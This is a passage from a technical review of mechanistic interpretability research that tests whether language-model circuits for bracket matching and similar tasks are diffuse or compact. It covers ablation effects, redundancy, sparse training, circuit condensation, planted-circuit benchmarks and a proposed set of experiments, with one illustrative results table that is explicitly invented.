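A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the statements, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement. Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which pushes it past its value on the false one. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal for the right verdict. Zero ablation therefore has opposite effects on the two prompts and doesn't simply remove the signal from either. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but it can still give a large dose to pairs whose values are close together.

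Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later units contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They swapped in a unit's value from the partner prompt, with the core dosed in both runs, and recorded how much of the verdict's margin disappeared. For doses between −1 and 1, they fitted a straight line:

contribution at dose λ = baseline + slope × λ

Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit's contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the median error was 9% of a unit's range of response. The slopes were generally larger for units whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output, so the coupling is at least partly visible in the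 weights before any ablation.

Summed over the two kinds of statement, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the verdict in the intact model and +1.1 at a dose of −1. Linear interpolation gives about −0.5 at a dose of 0, so removing the core's signal would only weaken the neuron's opposition to the verdict. The neuron would support the verdict only if the ablation pushed the core towards the opposite answer. An experimenter who did not know the dose could mistake that support for a backup switching on.

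The experiments cover one task at one answer position, and the researchers chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, where some standard ablations fall. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

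However, a negative slope does not rule out redundancy. A unit with a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 1 at a dose of −1. It follows the law exactly, yet in practice it would still be a backup. The straight lines are good evidence against a backup that stays off until the damage reaches some threshold, but they don't show whether another part can replace the core.

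The heads known as backups in GPT-2 small behave differently from one another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four most similar to Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were ablated. Head 2 in layer 10 behaved more like a true backup, and its contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the ablation. Head 2 in layer 11 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, so part of its apparent help came from no longer lowering the difference.

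### The smallest group whose removal destroys a behaviour

Even counting the necessary parts can miss redundant ones. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) defines a circuit's size as the smallest set of individually necessary components, measured just after a capability appears in training. Across seven capabilities and three sizes of Pythia model, removing one such component left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random other head left 100%. If the components contributed equally, removing one of two would leave 50% and removing one of six would leave 83%. Dong concludes that these circuits are AND arrangements, which need all their parts to work.

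This result comes partly from the definition, which counts a component as a part only if removing it destroys the capability. If A and B are in an OR arrangement, neither counts, because either one can preserve the capability without the other. To detect them, a researcher needs to find the smallest group whose joint removal destroys the behaviour. This differs from the smallest set sufficient for the behaviour. If ten parts are interchangeable, one is sufficient, but all ten must be removed to destroy the behaviour.

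| How many of the ten parts the behaviour needs | Individually necessary parts | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest group whose removal destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Any five | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Any one | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Removing parts one at a time finds every part in the first row but none in the other two. Redundancy may also develop after a capability appears, as it seems to have done among the first-layer heads of Pythia-1B, so measuring just after the capability appears could miss it.

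Redundancy is a real property of a trained network. If two heads can each do a job, an account that names only one is incomplete, which supports the view that the computation is distributed. But redundancy also hides both heads from a search that removes one at a time, as the view that localisation is unfinished would predict. It can also help produce different circuits for one task because, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, a greedy search has to choose between connections that are each dispensable. Small effects from single ablations therefore fit all these views, and telling them apart requires removing parts together. If removing a few components destroys the behaviour and removing random groups of the same size does not, single ablations had hidden a compact bottleneck. If the loss grows steadily with the number removed and no small group stands out, the computation is more likely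 to be distributed.

Joint losses can also mislead, because removing more components does not always do more damage. Shi and colleagues found this when they cut connections. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was running, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated.

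## Whether retraining can make a spread circuit compact

Researchers use ablation to study a network as training left it. They can also retrain the network, or train a new one, under pressure to use few parts, and then check whether it still performs the task.

If retraining a network with a spread circuit produces one that performs the same task equally well with a compact circuit, then the task does not require many parts. This does not show that the original circuit was compact all along, because retraining changed the weights and may have changed the method too. The result is less conclusive if the circuit stays large. The task may need many parts, or the retraining may have been too short, too restricted or stuck in a poor solution. The retrained network must also match the original on other tasks, since a network could simplify its bracket matching by getting worse at everything else.

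The small constructions and the bracket-only networks already show that a few parts are enough to handle synthetic brackets, so retraining is more informative for models that also have to predict ordinary code or text.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, gradually reducing the share they kept to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many of them.

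The team looked for circuits on 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes of a circuit were individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to a residual channel, and each connection was a single nonzero weight. For each task, the team learned an on/off switch for every node, penalising both wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. They replaced the activation of each node that was off with its average over the training text.

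They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. At the same task performance, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer connections on average. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network running severely impaired performance on the task, so the small circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

These tasks therefore do not need circuits as large as the dense model's. It is less clear how much simpler the computation became, because sparse training could have reduced the number of circuit parts partly by aligning the computation with the neurons and channels that the search counted.

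Setting many weights to zero does not guarantee a compact circuit either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined vision transformers, which classify images, after pruning removed many of their weights. Under resample ablation, the dense model's circuits contained 19.8% of its nodes. In a model with 70% of its weights removed, the circuits contained a share 1.09 percentage points larger. With 90% removed, the difference was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The OpenAI models were far sparser and learned their computations while being kept sparse, which may explain why their circuits shrank and these did not.

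### A bracket counter with seven nodes

One of the OpenAI tasks was to close a Python list with `]` if it was flat or `]]` if it was nested. This is much easier than Dyck(k, D) with several bracket types, because the model handles one bracket type and has to distinguish only two depths. The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four connections and works in three steps.

Each `[` token enters the residual stream as an embedding vector that marks it as an opening bracket. An attention channel in layer 2 then combines these marks into a detector that is active at every `[`.

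Second, the head containing that channel averages the detector's output over the text. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every earlier token about the same weight. It writes the average to one residual channel, whose magnitude represents the nesting depth.

Third, a head in layer 4 turns this graded signal into a decision. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, a learned term that absorbs attention when no token scores highly enough. With a single token of score x and a sink of score s, the token's share of the attention is:

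share = eˣ / (eˣ + eˢ)

The share is about 2% when x is 4 below s and about 98% when x is 4 above s. The head therefore writes almost nothing for a flat list and a strong signal for a nested one, and that signal raises the logit of `]]`.

An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the detector has the value 1 at each `[` and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opener in ten tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two openers averages 0.2, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no further openers, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit treats it as flat. An unmatched `[` in a comment before a flat list can make the circuit treat that list as nested.

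The OpenAI team predicted both failures from the circuit and produced them in the model. A comment with extra opening brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and a very long nested list made the unpruned model choose `]`. These predictions strongly support the explanation because they concern inputs outside the task used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may be averaging too, but they could fail for other reasons.

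The count of seven nodes depends on some simplification by hand. The team left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in the last layer, then rescaled two remaining signals to compensate. One head in layer 3 does essentially the same counting as the head in layer 2, and another copies its result. Replacing layer 3's contribution to the depth channel with a rescaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, while setting that contribution to zero raised it by 0.004. So layer 3 mostly amplifies a signal that already exists. Training had left some redundancy in the bracket circuit even under severe pressure to be sparse.

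The team chose this circuit for close study partly because it looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes, though much less than in dense models.

### From sparse models back to dense ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors multiply large, regular blocks of numbers efficiently but handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. The OpenAI team struggled to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they do not expect such models to match the most capable dense models.

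They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, learned maps that convert either model's activations into the other's. In part of the training, they ran text through some layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other, and penalised predictions that differed from the dense model's.

The team ran two tests of the result, neither involving brackets. In each, they changed one node in the sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model. Editing a node for the type of quotation mark sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. Editing a node that signals whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

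Both edits show that the dense model uses this information. Its circuit for computing the information may still be larger than the sparse model's, because a bridge can map one sparse node to a direction spread over many of the dense model's coordinates.

### Cutting connections and healing the model

*Circuit Condensation*, by Sai Adith Senthil Kumar, presents a method for concentrating one behaviour at a time in an existing model. The method freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank adapter, which is a set of small added matrices. In the examples measured, the adapter had 1–2% as many parameters as the model.

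In each round, the procedure ranks the remaining connections between heads, MLPs and the output by their estimated effect on the behaviour and cuts the weakest 30% by resample ablation. It then "heals" the model by training the adapter to reproduce the original model's predictions through the connections that remain. Training on the correct answers instead could teach the adapter a new way to reach them.

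The procedure accepts a cut only if accuracy on separate examples stays within 5 percentage points of the starting level. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, must also not rise by more than 5% on a mixed set of other prompts. If either test fails, the procedure restores the last accepted state and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar ran this on eight models and four behaviours, not including bracket matching. The table compares the results with those of the best established search method on the unmodified models, at similar accuracy.

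| Behaviour | Average reduction in connections | Condensed size across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.7 times | 4–169 |
| Induction | 18.2 times | 3–404 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1 times | 125–1,054 |
| Python documentation | 2.7 times | 3–1,877 |

The condensed circuit was smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Running the same cutting procedure without changing any weights gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average. Most of the reduction therefore came from changing the network, so a condensed circuit does not prove that the original search was careless.

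These counts leave out some complexity. A connection into an MLP counts as one, however much the MLP computes, and the adapter can change weights throughout the model. Three connections between large components can therefore involve much more than three simple operations. The adapter does not perform the task by itself, though, since accuracy fell to chance or below when every connection was closed.

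### The participation ratio and the controls

Healing might concentrate a behaviour even if no connections are cut. To test this, Senthil Kumar trained the adapter with every connection open and measured the participation ratio of the connections' estimated effects. The median ratio after healing was 0.99 of its starting value. The table lists several cases alongside the size of the circuit from the full procedure.

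| Behaviour and model | Participation ratio before | After healing alone | Connections after cutting and healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 50.7 | 50.5 | 58 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 331.0 | 328.3 | 18 |
| Indirect object, Qwen3-4B | 1,017.7 | 876.1 | 135 |
| Induction, Gemma-3-1B | 47.1 | 46.7 | 3 |
| Python documentation, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.5 | 97.0 | 475 |

The last column is a count, so it is not directly comparable with the ratios. But the rows show that a circuit's initial spread is a poor predictor of how far it will condense. The indirect-object circuit in Llama started out far more spread out than the documentation circuit in Qwen3-1.7B but ended up far smaller.

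Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers concentrated the effect somewhat. The participation ratio fell to 0.76 of its starting value, and a search of the fine-tuned models found circuits about half the original size. These circuits were still 4.7 times larger than the condensed ones, and perplexity rose by 37%, far above the limit for condensation.

The order of the cuts affected the size of the final circuits. When the procedure cut connections at random, the final circuits were a median of 50 times larger. When it tried to cut the most important connections first, it accepted no cuts. Gradual cutting was also necessary for the smallest circuits. For those with at most 16 connections, median accuracy was 0.965 after the full procedure, but only 0.026 when the other connections were cut all at once, leaving the same number, and the model then had a long period of healing.

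Another control tested whether the procedure makes the whole model sparser. After condensing one behaviour, Senthil Kumar searched for the circuits of all four behaviours. The indirect-object circuit became 16 times smaller in the models condensed for that behaviour, but the typical size of the other circuits did not change.

### Behaviours that stayed large

The circuits for agreement and documentation condensed least, though they had not reached their minimum size. On the documentation task, accuracy stayed at 100% in most models until the perplexity limit stopped the cutting. On agreement, accuracy sometimes improved as the circuit shrank. Senthil Kumar therefore describes these as valid circuits rather than the smallest possible ones.

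Differences between models support this reading. The documentation circuit kept 1,877 connections in Qwen3-0.6B but only three in Gemma-3-1B, where accuracy was 97%. The task therefore does not require hundreds of connections between components. Healing tended to lower perplexity in the Gemma models, so the limit rarely stopped the cutting there.

Training the adapter and the on/off switches for the connections at the same time, without repeated rounds, also found smaller circuits in some cases. In 20 of the 32 combinations, none of the settings tried produced a circuit that met the accuracy and perplexity limits. But for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this method found a valid circuit with five connections, where cutting and healing had stopped at 58. For agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, it found one with 21 instead of 263. Cutting and healing alone would have made both behaviours seem to need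 a much larger circuit than they do.

If retraining fails to make a circuit compact, that is weak evidence that the task needs many parts. The evidence would be stronger if several different methods produced circuits of about the same size, and if the same methods could recover a small circuit known to exist for a comparable task.

### Whether retraining keeps the mechanism

Condensed circuits resemble the original models in several ways. Across all runs, they gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. Their connections had also mattered before retraining. A larger circuit extracted from the original model by the same accuracy rule typically contained all of these connections, compared with 8% of a random set with the same number of connections.

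The same connections can have different effects after the weights change. Faumi (2026) gives an extreme example in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. Pruning the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest magnitude left all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit in place. Yet the contributions of the Name Movers changed sign, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time.

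For the indirect-object task, Senthil Kumar compared the condensed circuit in GPT-2 small with the one published by Wang and colleagues. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which were among the 26 in the published circuit. It kept all three main Name Movers but dropped three of the eight backup Name Movers and the whole previous-token stage.

Another test swapped the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads between prompts, which should make the model choose the other name. It did so on 93.0% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in a circuit of similar accuracy from the original model, and 64.5% in the full, unmodified model. Retraining may have made the task more dependent on this one route. Part of the gap may also come from other routes that are still active in the larger circuit and the full model. Either way, the condensed circuit follows the published mechanism more closely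 than GPT-2 itself does.

The adapted models also met the condition of equal performance only approximately. The limit on perplexity applied to one set of prompts, and on separate Wikipedia text their perplexity was a median of 9% higher than the originals'. The circuits may have become compact partly because the models lost some general ability.

### Different attention designs

Models trained for other purposes also differ in how concentrated their circuits are. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared the Pythia models with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. In this design, several heads share keys and values, whereas in ordinary attention each head has its own. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads per layer but two sets of keys and values.

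Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, choosing the most damaging head at each step, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of each behaviour. Venkatesh used only facts that every model in the same family answered correctly.

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
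| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to attention heads sharing keys and values, since disrupting one shared set affects every head that uses it. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Isolating the effect of the attention design would require models that differ only in that design.

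Like removal curves, these counts may reflect one necessary step rather than the size of the whole circuit. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both indirect objects and facts was in the first layer, so it may do early processing that every task needs. Ablating a random head in a middle layer did no damage, but that control cannot rule out a general role for the first layer.

The choice of prompts also strongly affected whether the same network looked diffuse or compact. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the 84 facts that all the Pythia models could recall, but only four on the 357 facts that it could recall itself. The comparison gives some reason to think that architecture affects concentration, but little basis for saying how much.

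### An agreement circuit that shrank during training

Following one model through training avoids differences in architecture and data. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject-verb agreement this way in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. The paired prompts differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

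They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong verbs, then tested necessity by mean ablation and sufficiency by copying activations from the other sentence:

necessity = (original gap − gap after ablation) / original gap

sufficiency = (original gap − gap after copying) / (original gap − gap on the other sentence)

At each checkpoint, they ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position and estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons were needed to reach 50% on both measures.

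Pythia-1B learned the task early, with 99.0% accuracy at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. The number of neurons then fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but was back at 41 by step 50,000. In the Pythia-410M runs, the number generally fell until about halfway through training and then levelled off. In two runs, it rebounded sharply when the training loss suddenly rose.

The smaller sets largely came from the earlier, larger ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. The attention heads changed more. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb's position. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the neurons now fed into or read from that head instead.

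Yao and colleagues built a circuit from the final checkpoint, using 18 neurons and that one head. Ablating it reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Copying its activations from the other sentence moved the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. The circuit performed about as well on sentences from Wikipedia. Within the head, a single direction carried nearly all the effect.

The circuit is incomplete. Yao and colleagues chose its components partly by hand and left out a second head that carries some of the number signal. They also excluded the first MLP because ablating it disrupted the model too broadly, though they suggest it may create that signal. The 18 neurons mainly pass the signal on and turn it into a choice of verb.

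The changes over training are still good evidence about what the task requires. The model already performed well when its circuit was more diffuse, so agreement did not need the extra neurons. The researchers used the same search throughout, so a better method cannot explain the decline, although the computation could have become better aligned with individual neurons. The bracket circuit in the same model, Pythia-1B, also shrank, from 24 components to 13. Ordinary training shrank both circuits without any explicit penalty on their size, so the spread at a given checkpoint may be only a stage in the network's development.

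## Experiments that would tell the readings apart

Before applying a search method to brackets, researchers should check that it finds circuits that someone has planted on purpose.

### Models with planted circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP's operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each token separately become MLPs, and operations that select tokens and average their values become attention heads. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are `x`. An MLP marks each `x` with a 1, and a head then averages the marks. The other components do nothing, so a correct circuit search should return exactly those two.

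Another of their programs checks whether parentheses balance, so a planted bracket circuit is available. But checking a string is a different task from predicting the next closing bracket.

In compiled models, most weights are zero and no features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting model still worked after going from 14 dimensions to 6. A sorting model also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would be the same direction). It seemed to have switched from using a separate direction for each target position to using a single number, so the original program no longer described the model exactly.

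In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a new transformer to follow the compiled one. They assign each part of the planted circuit to a head or MLP in the new model. During training, they swap internal values between inputs in both models and penalise the new model if its output differs from the compiled model's. They also swap the values of components outside the circuit, which could still influence the answer, and penalise any resulting error. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on programs and one on a simplified indirect-object circuit.

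In the 16 main models, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time. In 11 of the 16, swapping any circuit component changed it every time. Zero ablation separated the two groups less clearly. In one model, zeroing changed the output at least 75% of the time for at least half of the components outside the circuit. The models had been trained with swapped values, not zeros.

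In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs and kept eight of the resulting models. Most of the others failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. The researchers also found that 48 of the original models had the same circuits as eight others, so an average over the whole collection weights a few circuits heavily.

Tan and colleagues' results also show that a method can rank connections well and still misjudge which ones belong to the circuit. They trained a network to recognise circuit connections and tested it on 16 models it had not seen. Its median score was 0.946 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when they limited each predicted circuit to the true circuit's size, a median of 53% of the chosen connections were correct, and the method found 46% of the true ones. Because the median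 planted circuit contains 5.7% of the model's connections, a few wrong connections near the top of the list hardly affect the overall ranking but change much of the proposed circuit.

### Planting a diffuse circuit

Some planted circuits are large. The largest in the test set that Tan and colleagues used has 43 components and 66 connections. But the components of a diffuse circuit must also have small individual effects, and none of the 16 main models that Gupta and colleagues measured fits that description. In the closest model, the median circuit component changed the output 14% of the time, and no component outside the circuit did so more than 4% of the time. A search that tests one component at a time should therefore still find the circuit's boundary.

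The program-based models also have no normalisation layers, so they cannot reproduce the rescaling that hides part of a head's effect in ordinary language models. These benchmarks can show when a method makes a compact circuit look diffuse, but they are a poor test of whether a method reports a few components and misses a contribution spread over many others.

A better benchmark could start from a bracket program compiled into a transformer, where one head reads the type of the opening bracket. In a shared version, ten copies replace this head, and each writes a tenth of the original output. In a redundant version, all ten copies write the full output, and a later MLP caps their sum at the original level. Both versions give the same answers as the single-head model. A good localisation method should find one necessary head in the original, ten heads with equal shares in the shared version,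 and ten interchangeable heads in the redundant version.

Researchers could then train more realistic models to follow these circuits, but the training would have to preserve each head's share. Gupta and colleagues' indirect-object model does not ensure this, because it assigns each part of the circuit to an entire layer and leaves open how the layer's four heads divide the work.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

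Many searches use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so a flaw in that score can mislead even a thorough search. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for such a flaw in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. On one set of prompts, they measured faithfulness as the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. On a second set, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, on one task, a correct answer. Faithfulness misranks a pair if it favours the circuit that does worse on the second set.

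The first test used circuits made by swapping components in and out of published or planted ones. Faithfulness misranked circuits on all 14 tasks, and because no search produced these circuits, the misranking does not depend on a search method. The second test compared circuits from four automated searches. On four tasks in pretrained language models, with values outside the circuit resampled, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the search. The table gives the rates for all four searches together.

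| Replacement value used for faithfulness | Four language-model tasks | Ten planted-circuit tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Many of these errors are small. With resampled values on the language-model tasks, the preferred circuit was on average 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse, depending on the search. The second set contained only 100 prompts, each tested with three replacement values, so a gap of one point can mean three answers out of 300. But among the hand-edited circuits for these tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a gap of at least five points.

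The rates for averages and zeros are harder to interpret because the second set always used resampled values, which gives an advantage to a faithfulness score that also uses them. Still, the zero-ablation errors could be very large. In one planted model, faithfulness misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited copy, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 61 points worse.

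Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacement values disturb the components left in the circuit. They took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked and restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, some restoration made the better circuit score as more faithful, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. These results are good evidence that the replacement values contributed to the errors. But restored signals can carry information that the circuit would not compute on its own, so the corrected score is not a better measure of the circuit alone.

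Because the circuits in each pair were the same size, the study does not show whether faithfulness is biased towards circuits that are too small or too large. Even the size of a known circuit depends on how researchers count it. One planted circuit has 30 listed connections, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to reproduce everything its components send to the rest of the model. For brackets, researchers should therefore keep several candidate circuits at each size and check whether their ranking stays the same when the replacement value changes.

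### A programme for bracket matching

If a method passes these checks, seven proposed tests could help separate the readings for bracket matching. Researchers have already done related work on most of them. The view that the spread belongs to the computation has two columns in the table, because it can be a claim about the task or only about one trained network.

| Test | The task needs many parts | This network uses many parts | The search missed a compact circuit | Several circuits qualify |
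|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary depth and bracket types | Circuits grow in every accurate network | Growth differs between networks | Growth disappears with a better search | Several circuits at each setting |
| Refine the units | Large in all units | Large in all units | Small in suitable units | Several circuits in all units |
| Split the inputs by strategy | Each group needs a large circuit | Each group needs a large circuit | Each group has its own small circuit | Several circuits within a group |
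| Remove components together | Loss grows steadily | Loss grows steadily | A small group destroys the behaviour | Behaviour survives until every circuit fails |
| Run induction as a control | Only brackets look diffuse | Only brackets look diffuse | Induction looks diffuse too | Repeated searches disagree more on brackets |
| Repeat across seeds | Large in every seed | Size varies between seeds | Size varies as much between searches | Several circuits within each seed |
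| Condense and compare | Stays large | Shrinks, and the mechanism changes | Shrinks, and the mechanism stays | Different runs keep different circuits |

All the tests should use the same score, such as the logit of the correct closer minus that of a wrong one, and the same recovery threshold. Researchers should set the cut-offs in advance, as Shih and colleagues did.

### Changing the task

Varying the nesting depth D and the number of bracket types k tests whether the task itself needs a large circuit. The two-layer construction by Yao and colleagues suggests that greater nesting depth need not enlarge the circuit. Adding bracket types should also have little effect on its size, since identifying a type takes 1 bit with 2 types and only 4 bits with 16.

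The test needs several networks that solve each version of the bracket task equally well, including some trained to use few components. If all of them need more components as nesting depth increases, the task is probably why the circuits are spread out. Ji and colleagues used Dyck(2, 10) and Dyck(4, 16), which differ in both nesting depth and number of bracket types. Varying these separately would distinguish their effects.

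The strings should also have similar lengths and similar distances between openers and closers at every nesting depth. If the circuit grows while accuracy falls, the extra components might handle the deeper nesting, or they might be a collection of unreliable shortcuts.

### Changing the search

Researchers could test the method by searching the same model with finer and finer units, first whole heads and MLPs, then neurons, then pieces of the weight matrices. They should compare the number of parameters in each circuit as well as the number of units. The closest existing results are the angle-bracket graph and the neuron circuits for verb agreement, but they come from different models and tasks. If a small circuit works under ordinary ablation but fails under adversarial ablation, it might contain the main mechanism and lack only the parts that suppress other answers, or it might work only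 because ordinary ablation is too weak a test.

Splitting the inputs tests whether averaging has merged several mechanisms. For brackets, researchers can make the split without using circuit scores, because the shortcut of copying the most recent opener's type works only while that opener is unclosed. They could search for circuits separately in the positions where the shortcut works and in the rest, then compare the results with those from random groups of the same size. Rai, Geva and Yao instead grouped prompts by their circuit scores, which worked much better between tasks than within them. If the shortcut positions had a small circuit and the others a large one, mixing would explain some of the spread, but the large circuit could still be one distributed mechanism or a further mixture.

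Removing components together bears on both the method and the network, because it can reveal redundancy that single removals hide. Testing every combination is impossible, but Tan and colleagues derive a formula that could suggest where to start. Suppose two connections feed the same component, and replacing their signals changes its input by d₁ and d₂. For small changes:

interaction ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂

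Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that input. If the score is linear in that input, Q is zero and the two effects add. The approximation can fail for large changes, so researchers could use the formula to choose promising pairs and then measure their interactions directly.

Ji and colleagues have already removed the first-layer heads of Pythia-1B together. A fuller test would look for the smallest group of heads whose removal destroys bracket matching, and compare the effect with that of removing random groups from the same layers. If removing the smallest group also made the model worse on unrelated text, the result would be ambiguous, because those heads might do general processing rather than bracket matching specifically. To test whether several circuits can each match brackets, researchers would disable one complete circuit and check whether the behaviour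 survives, then disable the others too.

Induction can serve as a compact control for the method. Xu found that removing three heads eliminated most induction in Pythia-1B, so a pipeline that finds a large induction circuit there may be exaggerating spread. But Venkatesh had to remove more than 20 heads in several other Pythia models. If the induction and bracket circuits both look diffuse, either the pipeline exaggerates spread or both circuits really are diffuse. Running the pipeline on the models with planted single-head and ten-head circuits would help to decide which.

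### Changing the network

Repeating the search on networks trained from different random seeds tests whether circuit size depends on the trained network. Researchers first need to repeat the search within one network, using new prompts and a new search order. Differences between seeds are informative only if they are larger than the differences between these repeated searches. The comparison should cover circuit sizes and the roles of heads, because a head's number has no shared meaning across these networks.

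Yao, Boguraev and colleagues have already tracked verb agreement in ten runs of Pythia-410M, and He and colleagues have compared seeds on the indirect-object task. The ten Pythia runs could also be used to study bracket matching, if the models match brackets well enough. Large circuits in every seed would be ambiguous evidence, because either the task or the shared architecture and training method could produce them.

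Condensing changes one network's weights to test whether a compact solution is possible. Senthil Kumar condensed four behaviours, but not bracket matching. For brackets, researchers would also need to compare the mechanism before and after condensing. They could do this by removing the stack directions, blocking attention to the matching opener and swapping the required closer between strings. They should refit the stack directions after retraining, because the new weights may store the same information elsewhere.

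If the interventions have similar effects in the original and retrained models, and the connections that remain after retraining could already do most of the task before it, the compact circuit was probably there from the start. If removing the stack directions harms only the original model, retraining probably replaced the mechanism. If the circuit stays large, the result would be ambiguous, because another condensing method might shrink it.

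### A worked example

Suppose researchers apply the programme to a language model with a 26-component bracket circuit. All the results in this table are invented.

| Test | Invented result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted models | The method identifies the single, shared and redundant circuits | The method can recognise spread |
| Depth raised from 4 to 16 | 25 to 27 components in the language model, 5 throughout in small bracket-only networks | The task does not need many parts |
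| Finer units | 40% of parameters with whole components, 30% with weight pieces | Coarse units explain some of the spread |
| Split inputs | 17 components for shortcut positions, 24 for the rest, 25 for random groups | Mixing explains little of the spread |
| Eight strongest components | Separate losses add up to 38%, joint loss is 43%, random groups lose 6% | Single removals did not hide a bottleneck |
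| Induction | 5 components at the same threshold | The pipeline does not make everything look diffuse |
| Five seeds | 14 to 31 components, against 24 to 27 in repeated searches of one network | Size depends on the trained network |
| Condensing | 8 components, and removing the stack directions costs 45 points of accuracy before but 4 after | Retraining changed the mechanism |

Suppose also that a new search, barred from using any of the original 26 components, recovers only 30% of the behaviour. That counts against a second complete circuit made of entirely different components, but not against one that shares some of them. Together, the results favour the view that this trained network uses many parts. The bracket-only networks are the main evidence against the view that the task's structure explains the spread. The condensed model is weaker evidence because it solves the task differently.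 The results from using finer units and splitting the inputs give some support to the unfinished-localisation view, but most of the circuit remains after both changes.

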